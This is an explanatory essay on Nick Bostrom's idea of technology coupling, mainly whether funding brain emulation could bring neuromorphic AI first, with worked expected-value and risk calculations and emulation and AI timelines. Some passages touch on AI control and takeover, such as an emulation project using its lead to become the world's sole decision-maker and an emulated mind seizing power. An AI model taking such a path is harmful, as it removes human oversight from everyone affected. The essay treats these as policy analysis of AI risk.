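# Technology coupling in Nick Bostrom's case for differential technological development

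## What a technology coupling is, and which principle it complicates

A technology coupling is a predictable link between two technologies, in which developing one strongly tends to lead to the other. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), his book on machines that far surpass human intelligence. His main example links whole brain emulation, which reproduces a particular person's brain in software, to artificial intelligence that borrows some of the brain's methods without copying any particular brain. Before an emulation works, the scientists developing it may learn enough about how brains compute for other engineers to build this kind of AI, in which case money meant for emulation would have paid for the AI.

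A government or a donor might want the emulation but fear the AI. Couplings therefore matter most to people who hope to make the future safer by speeding up some technologies and slowing others, a policy Bostrom calls differential technological development. The policy makes sense only if somebody can steer technology, and many scientists doubt that.

### The futility objection

Bostrom imagines a policymaker who proposes to cut funding for a research field because of what it might eventually lead to. Researchers reply that the cut is futile because someone will develop the technology anyway if it is feasible, and that the more powerful it promises to be, the more certain its development is. Bostrom points out on page 229 that the same argument ought to count against funding increases, since the work would get done without them, yet hardly anyone uses it that way.

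Researchers' self-interest is one explanation, and national self-interest is another. Suppose a technology gives a small benefit B to the country that develops it and imposes a larger total harm H on everybody. If H will happen whoever develops the technology, even a mostly altruistic country does better to develop it and gain B than to abstain and still suffer its share of H. This reasoning holds only if abstaining makes no difference to H.

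Bostrom is willing to accept a strong version of that premise, which he formulated in *The Future of Humanity* (2009) as the technological completion conjecture. The conjecture is that humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops. He compares research effort to sand poured into a large box. Where the sand piles up depends on how one pours it, but enough sand fills the whole box. Similarly, people eventually reach a neglected capability by an indirect route, or general progress in instruments and understanding makes the direct route easy enough to need very little effort.

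The conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve however long people work on it, or research might go on forever without anyone developing the one technology that would supply it. The conjecture also concerns capabilities, not individual devices. Sandberg observes in *Differential Technology Development* that the number of potential machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, so there must be fairly simple machines that nobody will ever build.

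Sandberg also reviewed historical bans, and the record gives the futility objection some support. Restrictions tended to hold where a technology needed large and visible infrastructure, where few people wanted it, or where a single authority could decide and enforce. They tended to fail where the technology was cheap, easy to hide and in demand. The United States could not contain strong encryption in the 1990s because code is too easy to copy and share, whereas control over materials and key components has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. Sandberg finds no ban that was completely effective. But Bostrom's reply requires only delay, and Sandberg's cases are better evidence about delay than about what happens "eventually", because they cover decades, or a few centuries at most.

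That reply, on page 230, has two parts. First, development might stop, most obviously because of a catastrophe. Second, even if every capability does eventually arrive, it still matters when it arrives, who develops it and in what context. Sandberg suggests that if people had developed vaccines before they began long sea voyages, the New World might have escaped its massive pandemics, even though the final list of inventions would have been the same.

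### Differential technological development

From this Bostrom derives the principle that societies should slow the development of dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster), and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce it. Sandberg traces the idea to the 2014 book, but Bostrom first proposed it in a 2002 paper on existential risks, which Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) goes through passage by passage. Bostrom's 2002 argument started from the weakness of bans. A leaky ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach of a ban on tiny self-replicating machines could end humanity. People can still influence how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. In biotechnology, that would mean speeding up work on vaccines, sensors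 and protective gear while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

Nielsen thinks Bostrom gave up on bans too quickly. A ban that some people evade can still be worth having, just as house locks are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. He also doubts that people can reliably tell which technologies are protective. For example, many analysts of the American "Star Wars" program argued that a seemingly defensive missile shield would make the country behind it readier to strike first.

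In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues recast the principle as a tool for research funders and regulators, who would look at a whole portfolio of technologies and ask how changing their relative timing could reduce a specific risk. They write that the approach is practical only if people can anticipate what a technology will do and influence when it arrives, and they find that both are sometimes possible. Couplings make both harder, because a funder who judges a technology correctly may still overlook a second technology that comes with it, and changing when the first arrives may also change when the second does.

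### The definition and its two forms

On page 237 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines a technology coupling as a condition in which two technologies have "a predictable timing relationship". The tendency for work on one to bring about the other must be "robust", and the other must be either "a necessary precursor" or "an obvious and irresistible application or subsequent step". In note 11 to the chapter, he credits the term to the researcher Carl Shulman.

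A policymaker may want a technology, Y, that can't be developed without first developing another technology, X. In Sandberg's example, telescopes require clear glass, so anyone who pushes for telescopes also pushes for clear glass. That coupling is harmless. But if X is extremely undesirable, its harm comes before Y's benefit, and a bad enough X could prevent Y from ever being developed.

The other possibility is that Y arrives safely but immediately leads to an undesirable technology Z. Sandberg remarks that the airplane made bombing possible, a use people could envision before airplanes existed. In this case, the policymaker at least gets Y and may have a little time to prepare for Z. Bostrom argues that in either case, Y's own merits are not enough reason to accelerate it, and that the policymaker should also consider the technologies coupled to it.

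His main example fits neither pattern neatly. Brain-inspired AI is not a necessary precursor to brain emulation, and it cannot be a consequence of finished emulation because it would arrive first. It would be an application of unfinished work on emulation. The definition covers this case only if "developing" a technology includes attempts that have not yet succeeded and may never succeed.

Bostrom does not define "predictable" or "robust", but the purpose of the concept suggests how to read them. A link is predictable if people can see it early enough to act on it. For example, Sandberg recounts that Emanuel Swedenborg noted in 1714 that heavier-than-air flying machines would need motors with enough force for their weight. In the Soviet Union in the 1960s, Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar, but officials did not see the link to stealth aircraft. They told him the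 work had no significant military value, the censors let it through, and American engineers used it for the stealth bomber.

A robust tendency, on the same reading, does not depend on a lucky discovery or one laboratory's plans, and should persist if a different country does the work or a different agency pays for it. The word "irresistible" also involves motives. Sandberg describes a mechanism, the unilateralist's curse, that can make a bad step hard to prevent even among well-meaning people. If any one actor can take the step, and each may misjudge it, the chance that somebody takes it grows with the number of actors. With twenty independent actors, each with a 5 percent chance of error, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 64 percent (1 − 0.95²⁰).

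Couplings vary in strength. Bostrom's X and Z are extreme cases, since Y can't be reached without X and Z follows Y immediately. He says only that the degree of coupling for emulation is "debatable". The harm from a coupling also depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the completion conjecture is right, Z will arrive eventually whatever anyone does about Y, so the harm in pushing Y is that Z comes sooner, or before a safeguard that would otherwise have been ready. If other people are already pursuing Z as fast as they can, pushing Y may hardly change when Z arrives.

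### Ideas that resemble a coupling

A coupling involves two technologies, so it differs from the case where a single technology does both good and harm. Bostrom's example of that case, on page 232, is surveillance, which might help to suppress terrorism but might also keep a totalitarian regime in power permanently. Whether surveillance reduces risk overall is open to dispute. Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default, but notes that Bostrom listed it among the risk-reducing technologies in 2002. With a coupling, a policymaker can at least look for a route to Y that contributes less to Z.

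A coupling also differs from a preferred order of arrival. A coupling is a claim about which sequence of technologies an intervention will actually produce, while a preferred order is a judgment about which sequence would be best, and the best sequence may not be available. Bostrom makes such a judgment on page 231, where he argues that superintelligence should come before advanced nanotechnology, the manufacture of things with atomic precision. He reasons that superintelligence would reduce the dangers of nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would not reduce those of superintelligence, so humanity would face only the risks of superintelligence if it came first, and the risks of both if nanotechnology did. He concedes in a note that the reverse order might be better if an easier challenge taught people to cooperate.

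Bostrom imagines a "universal accelerator" that speeds up everything, including safety work. The same events would happen in the same order, only faster. A coupling, by contrast, does damage because pushing Y brings Z forward relative to everything else, including the work that might have made Z safe. Improvements in human intelligence are a more realistic case of broad acceleration. They would hasten both superintelligence and work on the control problem, which is how to ensure that a superintelligent system does what its makers intend. Bostrom tentatively expects work on the control problem to gain more, since it depends heavily on reasoning and less on experiment.

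### Lie detectors and embryos

Bostrom mentions further couplings in passing on page 238. A push toward emulation would boost neuroscience in general, which might bring faster progress in lie detection, techniques for manipulating people's minds, cognitive enhancement and medicine. These are weak cases by his own definition, because emulation would have to advance neuroscience and neuroscience would then have to advance each technology, and either step could fail.

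Bostrom acknowledges the weakness in the first link in note 13, where he writes that the size of the boost depends on how big the push is and where the resources come from. If all the extra money for emulation came from the budget for other neuroscience, there might be no net boost, unless focusing on emulation advanced neuroscience more effectively than the usual mix of projects. Whether this coupling exists may therefore depend on a budget decision, which would make "robust" a poor description of it. Even a reliable link to lie detection would not settle whether to worry, because Bostrom counts lie detection, like surveillance, among the technologies that could reduce some existential risks and increase others.

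His other minor example is that a push toward cognitive enhancement could speed up genetic selection and genetic engineering for traits unrelated to intelligence. He adds that this depends on the path. Better infant nutrition and the removal of lead from the environment both improve cognition, as he notes in chapter 2, but they involve no genetics and so have no such coupling. Embryo selection is tightly coupled to selection for other traits. It relies on large amounts of data about which genes go with a trait, without requiring an understanding of how they produce it, and in principle it works for any trait with appreciable heritability. A clinic that can select embryos for intelligence therefore has most of what it needs to select them for something else.

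### Emulation, neuromorphic AI and synthetic AI

The coupling Bostrom discusses most involves three kinds of machine intelligence. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, divides the routes to human-level AI in nearly the same way: AI built from the ground up, AI based loosely on the principles of the human brain, and whole brain emulation.

An emulation is software that reproduces a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. In the procedure Bostrom describes on page 30, scientists would scan a preserved brain in fine detail, have a computer reconstruct its network of neurons from the images, and run the resulting model on a sufficiently powerful machine. The model has to capture enough of how the brain functions to do the same intellectual work, but it need not predict exactly what the original brain would have done next.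 Bostrom also allows for less successful emulations, such as a distorted one with partly non-human dispositions, or a generic one that starts out somewhat like an infant, without the original person's memories and skills.

Neuromorphic AI, in Bostrom's sense, copies some features of the brain's organization but not faithfully enough to count as an emulation. A poor emulation is also an unfaithful copy, and in note 12 Bostrom suggests distinguishing the two by whether the system reproduces either the values or the full range of cognitive and evaluative tendencies of a particular individual or a generic human being. He chooses this criterion because those properties would plausibly make a difference to the control problem. A program whose wiring closely resembled the brain's could therefore still be neuromorphic AI, if it reproduced neither.

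Synthetic AI is AI designed without copying the brain's organization. Bostrom uses the phrase as a contrast to the other two and does not define it separately.

Since before Bostrom's book, engineers have often used "neuromorphic" to describe computer chips with circuits that imitate neurons. Bostrom uses the word to describe the design of a mind, whatever hardware it runs on, so neuromorphic AI in his sense could run on an ordinary processor. A neuromorphic chip can also run programs that aren't based on the study of the brain.

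## How work on brain emulation could produce neuromorphic AI first

Someone who thinks that emulations would be safer than other advanced AI has an obvious reason to fund emulation research. Bostrom argues on pages 236–237 that the funding may be a mistake even if emulations are safer. His argument has four premises:

1. Emulation is the safest route to superintelligence, because the control problem is much easier to solve for emulations.
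2. Work toward emulation yields brain data and models of brain circuits that engineers can use before any emulation exists.
3. A push for emulation would therefore tend to bring neuromorphic AI first.
4. Neuromorphic AI is less safe than the synthetic AI that people would otherwise have built.

If all four hold, a funder who supports brain emulation as the best outcome may get neuromorphic AI, the worst one. Supporting synthetic AI, the second best, may therefore lead to a better result.

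Bostrom grants for the sake of argument that emulations are safer than AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* disputes this, arguing that emulations are not obviously more trustworthy and that people might learn as much about human values, more cheaply, from humans and language models. Anyone who agrees has no safety reason to push for emulation, so the coupling is a problem for people who think emulations are safer.

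### A worked example

Whether a push for emulation is worthwhile depends on how likely it is to produce neuromorphic AI instead. As an illustration, suppose that emulation is worth 100, synthetic AI 60 and neuromorphic AI 0, and that synthetic AI would arrive first without the push. Let q be the probability that the push leads to emulation, given that it changes the outcome. In those cases the expected value is 100q with the push and 60 without it, so the push is worthwhile only if q is above 60 percent, which means the chance of neuromorphic AI must be below 40 percent.

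Cases in which the push changes nothing add neither gain nor loss. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that the push changes nothing, a 10 percent chance that it brings emulation and a 20 percent chance that it brings neuromorphic AI. The expected gain is 0.1 × 40 = 4 and the expected loss is 0.2 × 60 = 12, for an average net loss of 8. If the chances of emulation and neuromorphic AI are swapped, the push gains 2 on average, because it now brings emulation in two-thirds of the cases where it changes the outcome. A higher chance that the push changes nothing shrinks the expected gain and the expected loss by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect which is larger.

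The 60 percent threshold depends on how bad neuromorphic AI is. If E, S and N are the values of emulation, synthetic AI and neuromorphic AI, the threshold is (S − N)/(E − N). If neuromorphic AI is worth 40 instead of 0, the threshold falls to 33 percent. If it is worth 60, the same as synthetic AI, pushing for emulation can't do harm.

### What AI has taken from the study of brains

Bostrom thinks emulation research would have a good chance of enabling neuromorphic AI before emulation is complete, because he expects researchers to collect a wealth of anatomical data and build much better models of cortical networks along the way. He expects this even though he says emulation itself might need no major theoretical insight, since scientists would only have to model small parts of the brain, such as the different types of neuron, without understanding how cognition works.

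He supports this with a list of AI techniques that came from the study of living things. Artificial neural networks go back to the McCulloch–Pitts neuron, a simple mathematical model of a nerve cell, and the perceptron, an early network that learned from examples. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, drew on behaviorist psychology. Genetic algorithms drew on evolution, swarm intelligence on insect colonies, and some robot controllers on animal locomotion.

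The list shows that engineers readily borrow from biology, but it is weaker evidence for the coupling than its length suggests. Only the artificial neurons and networks came from work on the anatomy of nervous systems, and none of the techniques needed the detailed wiring data that an emulation project would collect. Neuroscience and AI have also diverged. In The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist who has worked at Google Brain and Meta, discusses how this happened and where the two fields might still meet.

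Bostrom puts more weight on what neuroscientists have yet to discover. They might learn how the brain stores structured information in memory, or whether the cortex has a standard processing unit and how such units are wired and learn. That last discovery would be more a blueprint than an inspiration, because an engineer who knew the unit's wiring and learning rule could connect many copies of it without reproducing anybody's brain.

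Brain mapping has already helped AI in a more modest way. Google engineers developed TensorStore, a software library for managing very large datasets, as part of their brain-mapping work, and Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain* reports that machine learning developers now use it widely. But TensorStore isn't modeled on the brain and is as useful for synthetic AI as for neuromorphic AI, while Bostrom's argument depends on spillovers that favor neuromorphic AI.

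### Partial brain emulations

Bostrom adds in note 12 that a system may need rather high fidelity to meet his criterion for an emulation. The stricter the criterion, the more useful systems researchers could build that don't meet it.

Opponents of emulation research call these partial brain emulations, meaning any model, method or finding that reproduces some of what makes brains intelligent, but not a whole person. A partial emulation need not speak or think. An accurate long-term simulation of one neuron would count, because it would have to capture how the neuron changes as the brain learns.

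Partial emulations would come first because some parts of the brain are much harder to study than others. Electrical signals last milliseconds, while changes in gene activity or in a neuron's shape can take hours or days. Instruments that cover a large region usually sacrifice detail or speed. Researchers will therefore probably be able to model some parts well while others remain out of reach. A project could conceivably learn nothing useful for years and then everything at once, but that seldom happens in science.

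A cautious project would emulate fruit flies, mice and small primates before humans. Supporters regard this as a safeguard, since ordinary scientists can test whether an emulated mouse behaves like a mouse. But while the project moved on to primates, somebody else could take the mouse model, multiply its cortex many times over and train it for other tasks.

Machine learning would make it easier to build a brain model that works without faithfully copying a human brain. Where researchers can't measure how part of a brain operates, they can train a model until it matches recordings or behavior, or performs a task well. Some models of the fruit fly brain already get their missing parameters this way. Stanford scientists plan to train a "digital twin" of the human brain on data they will collect over five years, though The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human*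 (2026) notes doubts about whether it is feasible or useful. A trained model may not work the way the brain does. It could match a person for thirty seconds and then diverge because it doesn't learn as a human does. Each gap researchers fill this way can make the system more capable while weakening the reason for trusting it, which was that it copied a human being.

A project could try to avoid producing anything dangerous on the way to a full emulation. It might model only the fast electrical signals and leave out the slower changes behind learning, but an emulation that can't form new concepts or long-term memories would be little help with the control problem. It might try to copy the brain without understanding it, but a team that can copy a whole brain could have copied a piece of cortex earlier. Or it might keep everything secret until the emulation was finished. A large staff would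 then have to keep the secret for many years, even as some of them left for other jobs, and just the news that a method works would help outsiders. A leak seems more likely than not.

The argument is most convincing as a conditional. If a project ever produces a working human emulation, it must earlier have been able to put part of human intelligence into a computer, and we can know this without knowing which branch of neuroscience will matter most. The conditional doesn't establish that outsiders could use that part to build better AI than they would have had anyway. Even people who make the argument grant that neuroscience has contributed little to AI so far, which they attribute to how little of the brain anyone can yet emulate. They may be right, but if so, the historical record offers little support for their prediction or Bostrom's.

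Some defenders of emulation reply that a leak would hardly matter, because AI companies are advancing quickly without copying brains. But people often want emulations because they could do things existing AI can't. If that is true, AI companies would want the parts responsible for those abilities. The reply is more persuasive from someone who values emulations only for their human motives.

At least one well-funded company is looking for such parts. The startup Flourish, which develops AI models inspired by the human brain, has raised $500 million, about a fifth of it from Jeff Bezos, at a valuation of $2.5 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026), citing Wired. Flourish wants its models to use much less power than large language models, and it calculates that a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times more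 energy than the brain to process information. A company like this would have a strong reason to adopt a good circuit model from an emulation project, which is the kind of incentive that the word "irresistible" in Bostrom's definition requires. Yet Flourish is pursuing brain-inspired AI without waiting for such a project, and if it would succeed anyway, a push for emulation would make less difference to the arrival of neuromorphic AI.

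### Choosing which research to speed up

A supporter of emulation might hope to fund only work that does little for AI. In note 26, Bostrom suggests that scanning technology is probably a better choice than computational models of neurons. He sees little point in funding computer hardware, because commercial interests already drive it. Better scanning would also let the first emulations come from many different people instead of a few, and it would make hardware more likely to be the last obstacle, which would tend to slow the transition to superintelligence.

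The economist Robin Hanson had favored cell modeling. His blog post "Bad Emulation Advance" divided the task into computing power, brain scanning and cell modeling. The opening post of *OpenWorm and differential technological development*, an online discussion from May 2014, concluded from his arguments that cell modeling deserved support, ideally at the expense of faster hardware. If good cell models exist early, the first emulations will have to run on weaker machines, so their impact should build gradually. Hanson's advice and Bostrom's would both leave hardware until last. But Bostrom expects cell models to spill over into neuromorphic AI, which is a reason to prefer scanning.

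The discussion was about a donation to OpenWorm, an open-source project to simulate the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 959 cells, 302 of them neurons. OpenWorm raised $121,000 on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in May 2014. The donor had pledged $250, then added that the project might be a bad idea because of the risk from neuromorphic AI. One participant answered that cell simulation would bring gradual change and no sudden superintelligence. The donor was not reassured, since gradual change could still give people increasingly powerful systems that they can't control.

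OpenWorm's coordinator defended publishing everything, arguing that private work would concentrate power. That is a reasonable worry, but open publication also lets anyone use the models for AI. A worm with 302 neurons may be too simple for this to matter, but a project emulating a mouse brain would have to choose between spreading power widely and limiting how much its work contributes to neuromorphic AI.

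The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes defends brain mapping for another reason. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), he asks whether faster progress in connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons, would make the arrival of superhuman AI go better or worse. Byrnes suspects that most emulation research does harm. But he doubts that a whole-brain map would add much to what AI engineers can learn about the cortex, because neuroscientists have already published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex and a detailed map of part of it. A map also records the brain at only one moment, so it might show what an animal knows but not how it figures out something new.

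Byrnes expects a map to be far more useful for understanding innate drives. He attributes these to a separate part of the brain, made up of a few thousand interconnected groups of neurons with particular jobs, such as keeping track of loneliness. Neuroscientists carefully describe about ten such groups a year, and a full map would help them choose which to study first. Knowing how the brain produces compassion might help people build AI that has it.

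Critics reply that a map of the whole brain includes the cortex, that the human cortex may have unexpected features the mouse cortex lacks, and that publishing the map would make partial emulations easier to build. Much of the disagreement is about goals. Somebody who mainly wants to delay advanced AI will object even to a slight acceleration, whereas Byrnes would accept a small risk of one in return for likely progress on the control problem. Bostrom and Byrnes both favor scanning, but Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on anyone ever building an emulation.

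*Digital people could make AI safer* suggests that the neuroscience behind brain emulation could first lead to high-bandwidth connections between brains and computers, which might help people align AI. It also expresses doubt that neuroscience would help create more human-like AI.

Eth (2017) proposes speeding up the development of nanoscale neural probes, particles or devices that would monitor neurons from inside a living brain. He argues that much of the brain's information processing happens at a scale smaller than a cell, so emulation is unlikely without such probes. Neuromorphic AI, which imitates the brain more loosely, might not need them, in which case developing them would favor emulation. But a device that recorded every neuron in a large circuit, together with its chemical signals, would also be an excellent way to learn how the circuit computes, which would help the designers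 of neuromorphic AI. Eth's proposal therefore helps only if the probes advance emulation more than they advance neuromorphic AI.

### Whether neuromorphic AI would be less safe

On pages 244–245, Bostrom argues that neuromorphic designs are less safe on average than synthetic ones, though he allows that some synthetic designs would be worse than some neuromorphic ones. His main reason is that engineers who copy pieces of a brain may not need to understand how the resulting system will work, whereas those who build a system from the ground up usually need to understand it fairly well. He also points out that neuromorphic AI, unlike an emulation, would not have human motives by default. In note 27 he adds that it might lack a human pattern of strengths and weaknesses, which would make its abilities harder to predict.

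The points about motives and abilities show that neuromorphic AI is worse than emulation, but not that it is worse than synthetic AI, which also has no human motives by default. The comparison with synthetic AI therefore depends on how well people understand each kind of AI, and the facts about that have changed since 2014. In the OpenWorm discussion, the donor hoped "more mathematically pure AI methods" would advance instead of neuromorphic ones.

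Developers of today's large models choose an architecture and training data, and an automatic procedure then sets billions of numerical parameters. Interpretability researchers study what those parameters compute, but can so far explain only parts of it. If the AI that people would otherwise build is this poorly understood, poor understanding is no longer a reason to prefer it to neuromorphic AI.

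It makes more sense to call large language models synthetic than neuromorphic. Bostrom's definition of neuromorphic AI requires a system to mimic aspects of the cortex's organization, and engineers did not copy the models' layout or training procedure from cortical circuits. One could object that the models' artificial neurons descend from the McCulloch–Pitts model. On that loose reading, neuromorphic AI has already arrived, and a push for emulation can't bring it first. If the models are synthetic, the gap in safety between synthetic and neuromorphic AI, on which the argument depends, is much smaller than it looked in 2014. In the worked example, the smaller gap raises the value of neuromorphic AI toward 60 and lowers the success rate that a push for emulation needs.

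Neuromorphic AI could still be the more dangerous kind for a reason Bostrom doesn't give. If the brain's methods let a machine learn from far less experience than today's models need, neuromorphic AI might become more capable than those models while its developers have less practice controlling it.

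## Whether emulation should be promoted once couplings are counted

On page 238, Bostrom points to a second coupling, between emulation and AI itself. This coupling would still cause trouble even if a push for emulation succeeded, no neuromorphic AI appeared along the way, and people handled the arrival of emulations without disaster.

### The second transition

Bostrom expects mature AI to be more powerful than emulation, for reasons he gives in note 23. Human minds exchange knowledge slowly through language, whereas copies of an AI program could pass skills to each other directly. Designers could also leave out parts of the mind that evolved for problems that don't arise inside a computer, and add new modules easily. Once mature AI exists, emulations are useful mainly for preserving individual people. But emulations wouldn't make AI obsolete, so somebody would probably still develop it.

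A world that develops emulation first therefore faces two dangerous transitions, the arrival of emulation and the later arrival of more powerful AI, while a world that develops AI first may face only one. The coupling between emulation and AI is looser than Bostrom's definition suggests, because AI might well arrive without any help from emulation. The problem with promoting emulation is that it adds its own risk without removing the risk from AI.

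In note 24, Bostrom gives the total risk as p1 + (1 − p1)p2, where p1 is the chance of a terminal failure in the first transition and p2 is the chance of one in the second, given that humanity survived the first. If p1 is 10 percent and p2 is 20 percent, the total is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 28 percent. Developing emulation first is then safer only if developing AI first carries a risk above 28 percent.

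The formula also shows how much emulations must reduce the risk from AI for emulation first to be safer. If AI first carries a 30 percent risk and p1 is still 10 percent, emulation first is safer only if p2 is below about 22 percent, so emulations must cut the risk from AI by more than a quarter. If AI first carries a 60 percent risk, a cut of about 7 percent is enough. If it carries a 5 percent risk, no cut is enough, because the arrival of emulations alone carries a 10 percent risk. This is why Bostrom thinks emulation first should appeal only to people who are quite pessimistic about humanity's ability to manage AI.

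Bostrom expects the second risk to be lower than the risk from AI today. Fast and numerous emulations would be closer to the AI in ability than biological humans are, which should make the AI easier to control, though he gives this little weight because the gap could still be wide. Emulations could also work on the control problem. Bostrom imagines a project that has a six-month lead over its nearest rival and runs cooperative, patient emulations 100,000 times faster than humans. These emulations would have 50,000 subjective years to work before facing competition from other emulations. If the project used its lead to become the world's sole decision-maker, it could give them as long as they needed.

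The first emulations would probably be much slower than that. In the 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, djbinder, a user of the forum LessWrong, estimates that they could run at up to about five times human speed. The computer must update every neuron 10,000 times per simulated second, and thousands of chips must finish each step before any can start the next. At ten times human speed, each step would have to finish within 10 microseconds, but the neuron calculations alone take about 11.

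An emulation running at five times human speed would do two and a half years of work during a six-month lead. Djbinder calculates that 1 percent of the world's AI chips at the end of 2027 could run about 50 emulations. Together they would do 125 years of work, about as much as 250 human researchers do in six months. Bostrom's example assumes fast hardware, which later machines may provide, but a project with a short lead would have to use the machines available at the time.

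### Whether emulations would be safer than AI

The size of p1 depends on how safe emulations are. On pages 242–243, Bostrom considers three advantages emulations might have over AI and gives reasons to doubt each.

An emulation's abilities should be easier to predict than those of an AI designed from scratch, because people have long experience of what human minds can and can't do. But that experience is with unmodified minds, and nobody knows how an emulation would respond to changes meant to make it smarter. Bostrom thinks careful programmers might design an AI that stays predictable as it changes, though developers of today's large models haven't managed this.

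Another argument for emulation is that an emulation might inherit human motives. Bostrom replies that copying a person's values may require very high fidelity, and that humans can be selfish and cruel. Even a good person might behave badly after becoming superhumanly intelligent and getting a chance to take over the world.

Djbinder's account of the science makes the fidelity problem look harder. The rules by which connections between neurons change over hours and days are poorly understood and seem sensitive to small chemical differences. Antidepressants alter emotional processing, for example, and a small variation in a single enzyme affects how people think. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might resemble the original person after long-term drug use. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains. That would prevent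 a project from choosing an exceptionally trustworthy person to copy, which Bostrom hoped it would do.

It would be hard to tell from behavior alone whether a copy was faithful. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish an emulation, which reproduces the internal causes of behavior, from a simulation, which reproduces only the behavior. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It might imitate the writer convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. People who want emulations for safety need them to behave well in untested situations, where a simulation is most likely to fail.

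The last supposed advantage is a slower takeoff, meaning a slower rise from human-level to superhuman intelligence. Emulations need more computing power than efficient AI would, so there might be less spare hardware for them to expand into when they first work. Bostrom isn't convinced, and *Superintelligence 27*, a 2015 guide for an online reading group on his book, suggests that progress in emulation could be unusually abrupt, because a brain model that lacks one essential part might do little useful work until somebody adds it. A slower takeoff would help with the control problem, but it would also make many competing powers more likely to emerge, which Bostrom doubts is desirable.

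### Bostrom's conditions for promoting emulation

On page 245, Bostrom concludes that promoting emulation is most attractive to someone who:

1. is very pessimistic about humans solving the control problem for AI;
2. is not too worried about neuromorphic AI, competing powers or the second transition;
3. expects emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time by default;
4. wants superintelligence to arrive neither very early nor very late.

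Note 28 makes the third condition stricter. Promoting emulation changes the order of arrival only if AI would otherwise arrive shortly before emulation. Suppose AI will arrive in 2045 and a push brings emulation forward by five years. If emulation would have come in 2048, it now comes in 2043, ahead of AI. If it would have come in 2040, it would have been first anyway, and the push only leaves less time to prepare. If it would have come in 2060, AI still arrives first, and the push may do little except bring AI sooner by stimulating neuromorphic research.

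People can disagree about the other conditions because they have different values or different views of human competence. The third condition is a forecast, and there is much more evidence about it now than when Bostrom wrote. He was confident that emulation was at least fifteen or twenty years away because it needed much laborious preparation, but he thought an unexpected idea could produce AI at any time.

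### When emulation might arrive

Scientists are still far from emulating a human. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. The record for the worm *C. elegans* is about half. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to individual connections is about one cubic millimeter, less than a millionth of the whole, and proofreaders have fully checked only 104 of its neurons. Fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation.

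The most advanced models are of insects. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems presented a software copy of a fruit fly's 139,255 neurons that can make a simulated body walk and groom itself. The copy can't form memories, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a summary of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, says that good emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars or less. It envisages an international effort to emulate humans, costing over $10 billion, "in about a decade or more".

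On optimistic assumptions, Schons, who led the report, expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s and a human one by the late 2040s, for tens of billions of dollars, but only if emulation of a much smaller brain succeeds first. He adds that human emulation could easily take 20 to 50 years longer. Djbinder's memo puts human emulation in the mid-2040s at the earliest, but this is hardly independent evidence, since the memo relies mainly on the report and quotes Schons's estimate. An older statistical model by Sandberg, described on the blog Overcoming Bias, gave a 10 percent chance of emulation before 2040 and a 50 percent chance before 2059, assuming that it ever arrives.

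Forecasts for AI give much earlier dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published by the AI Futures Project in November, predict that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

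Their biggest source is an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, so the forecast could easily be wrong by years. Even if AI arrived fifteen years later than forecast, it would still come before the late 2040s. The default dates for AI and emulation would be close only if AI stalled for about two decades or emulation advanced far faster than its researchers expect.

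More money probably couldn't close the gap. Djbinder thinks even a billion dollars would have almost no useful effect if human-level AI arrives within five years, because a field this small would need years to hire and train people and build laboratories.

### AI as a route to emulation

If AI comes first, it could help produce emulations. AI already helps with brain mapping. Schons reports that Google's program PATHFINDER reduces the human work of checking traced neurons about eightyfold. More capable AI could do the rest of the checking and design better experiments.

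Even so, djbinder expects emulation to arrive at least about a year after human-level AI, because the remaining steps are physical and mostly have to happen in order. Working out how neurons change over time would take 3 to 12 months, since lab-grown neurons need 1 to 3 months to mature. Testing the method on a mouse and scanning a human brain would each take another 2 to 4 months. The total is 7 to 20 months, assuming enormous spending and few failures. Schons is more cautious about how much AI can speed up a process with dozens of interdependent steps.

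AI now looks more likely to lead to emulation than emulation to AI. But it is doubtful that this link is a technology coupling in Bostrom's sense, because emulation may not be an "irresistible" application of AI. Djbinder estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run, mainly because the computer must keep the state of trillions of connections in memory. A senior professional costs about $200 an hour. Few companies would pay so much more for human-level work, so emulation would depend on people who specifically want an emulated human mind, perhaps to preserve themselves.

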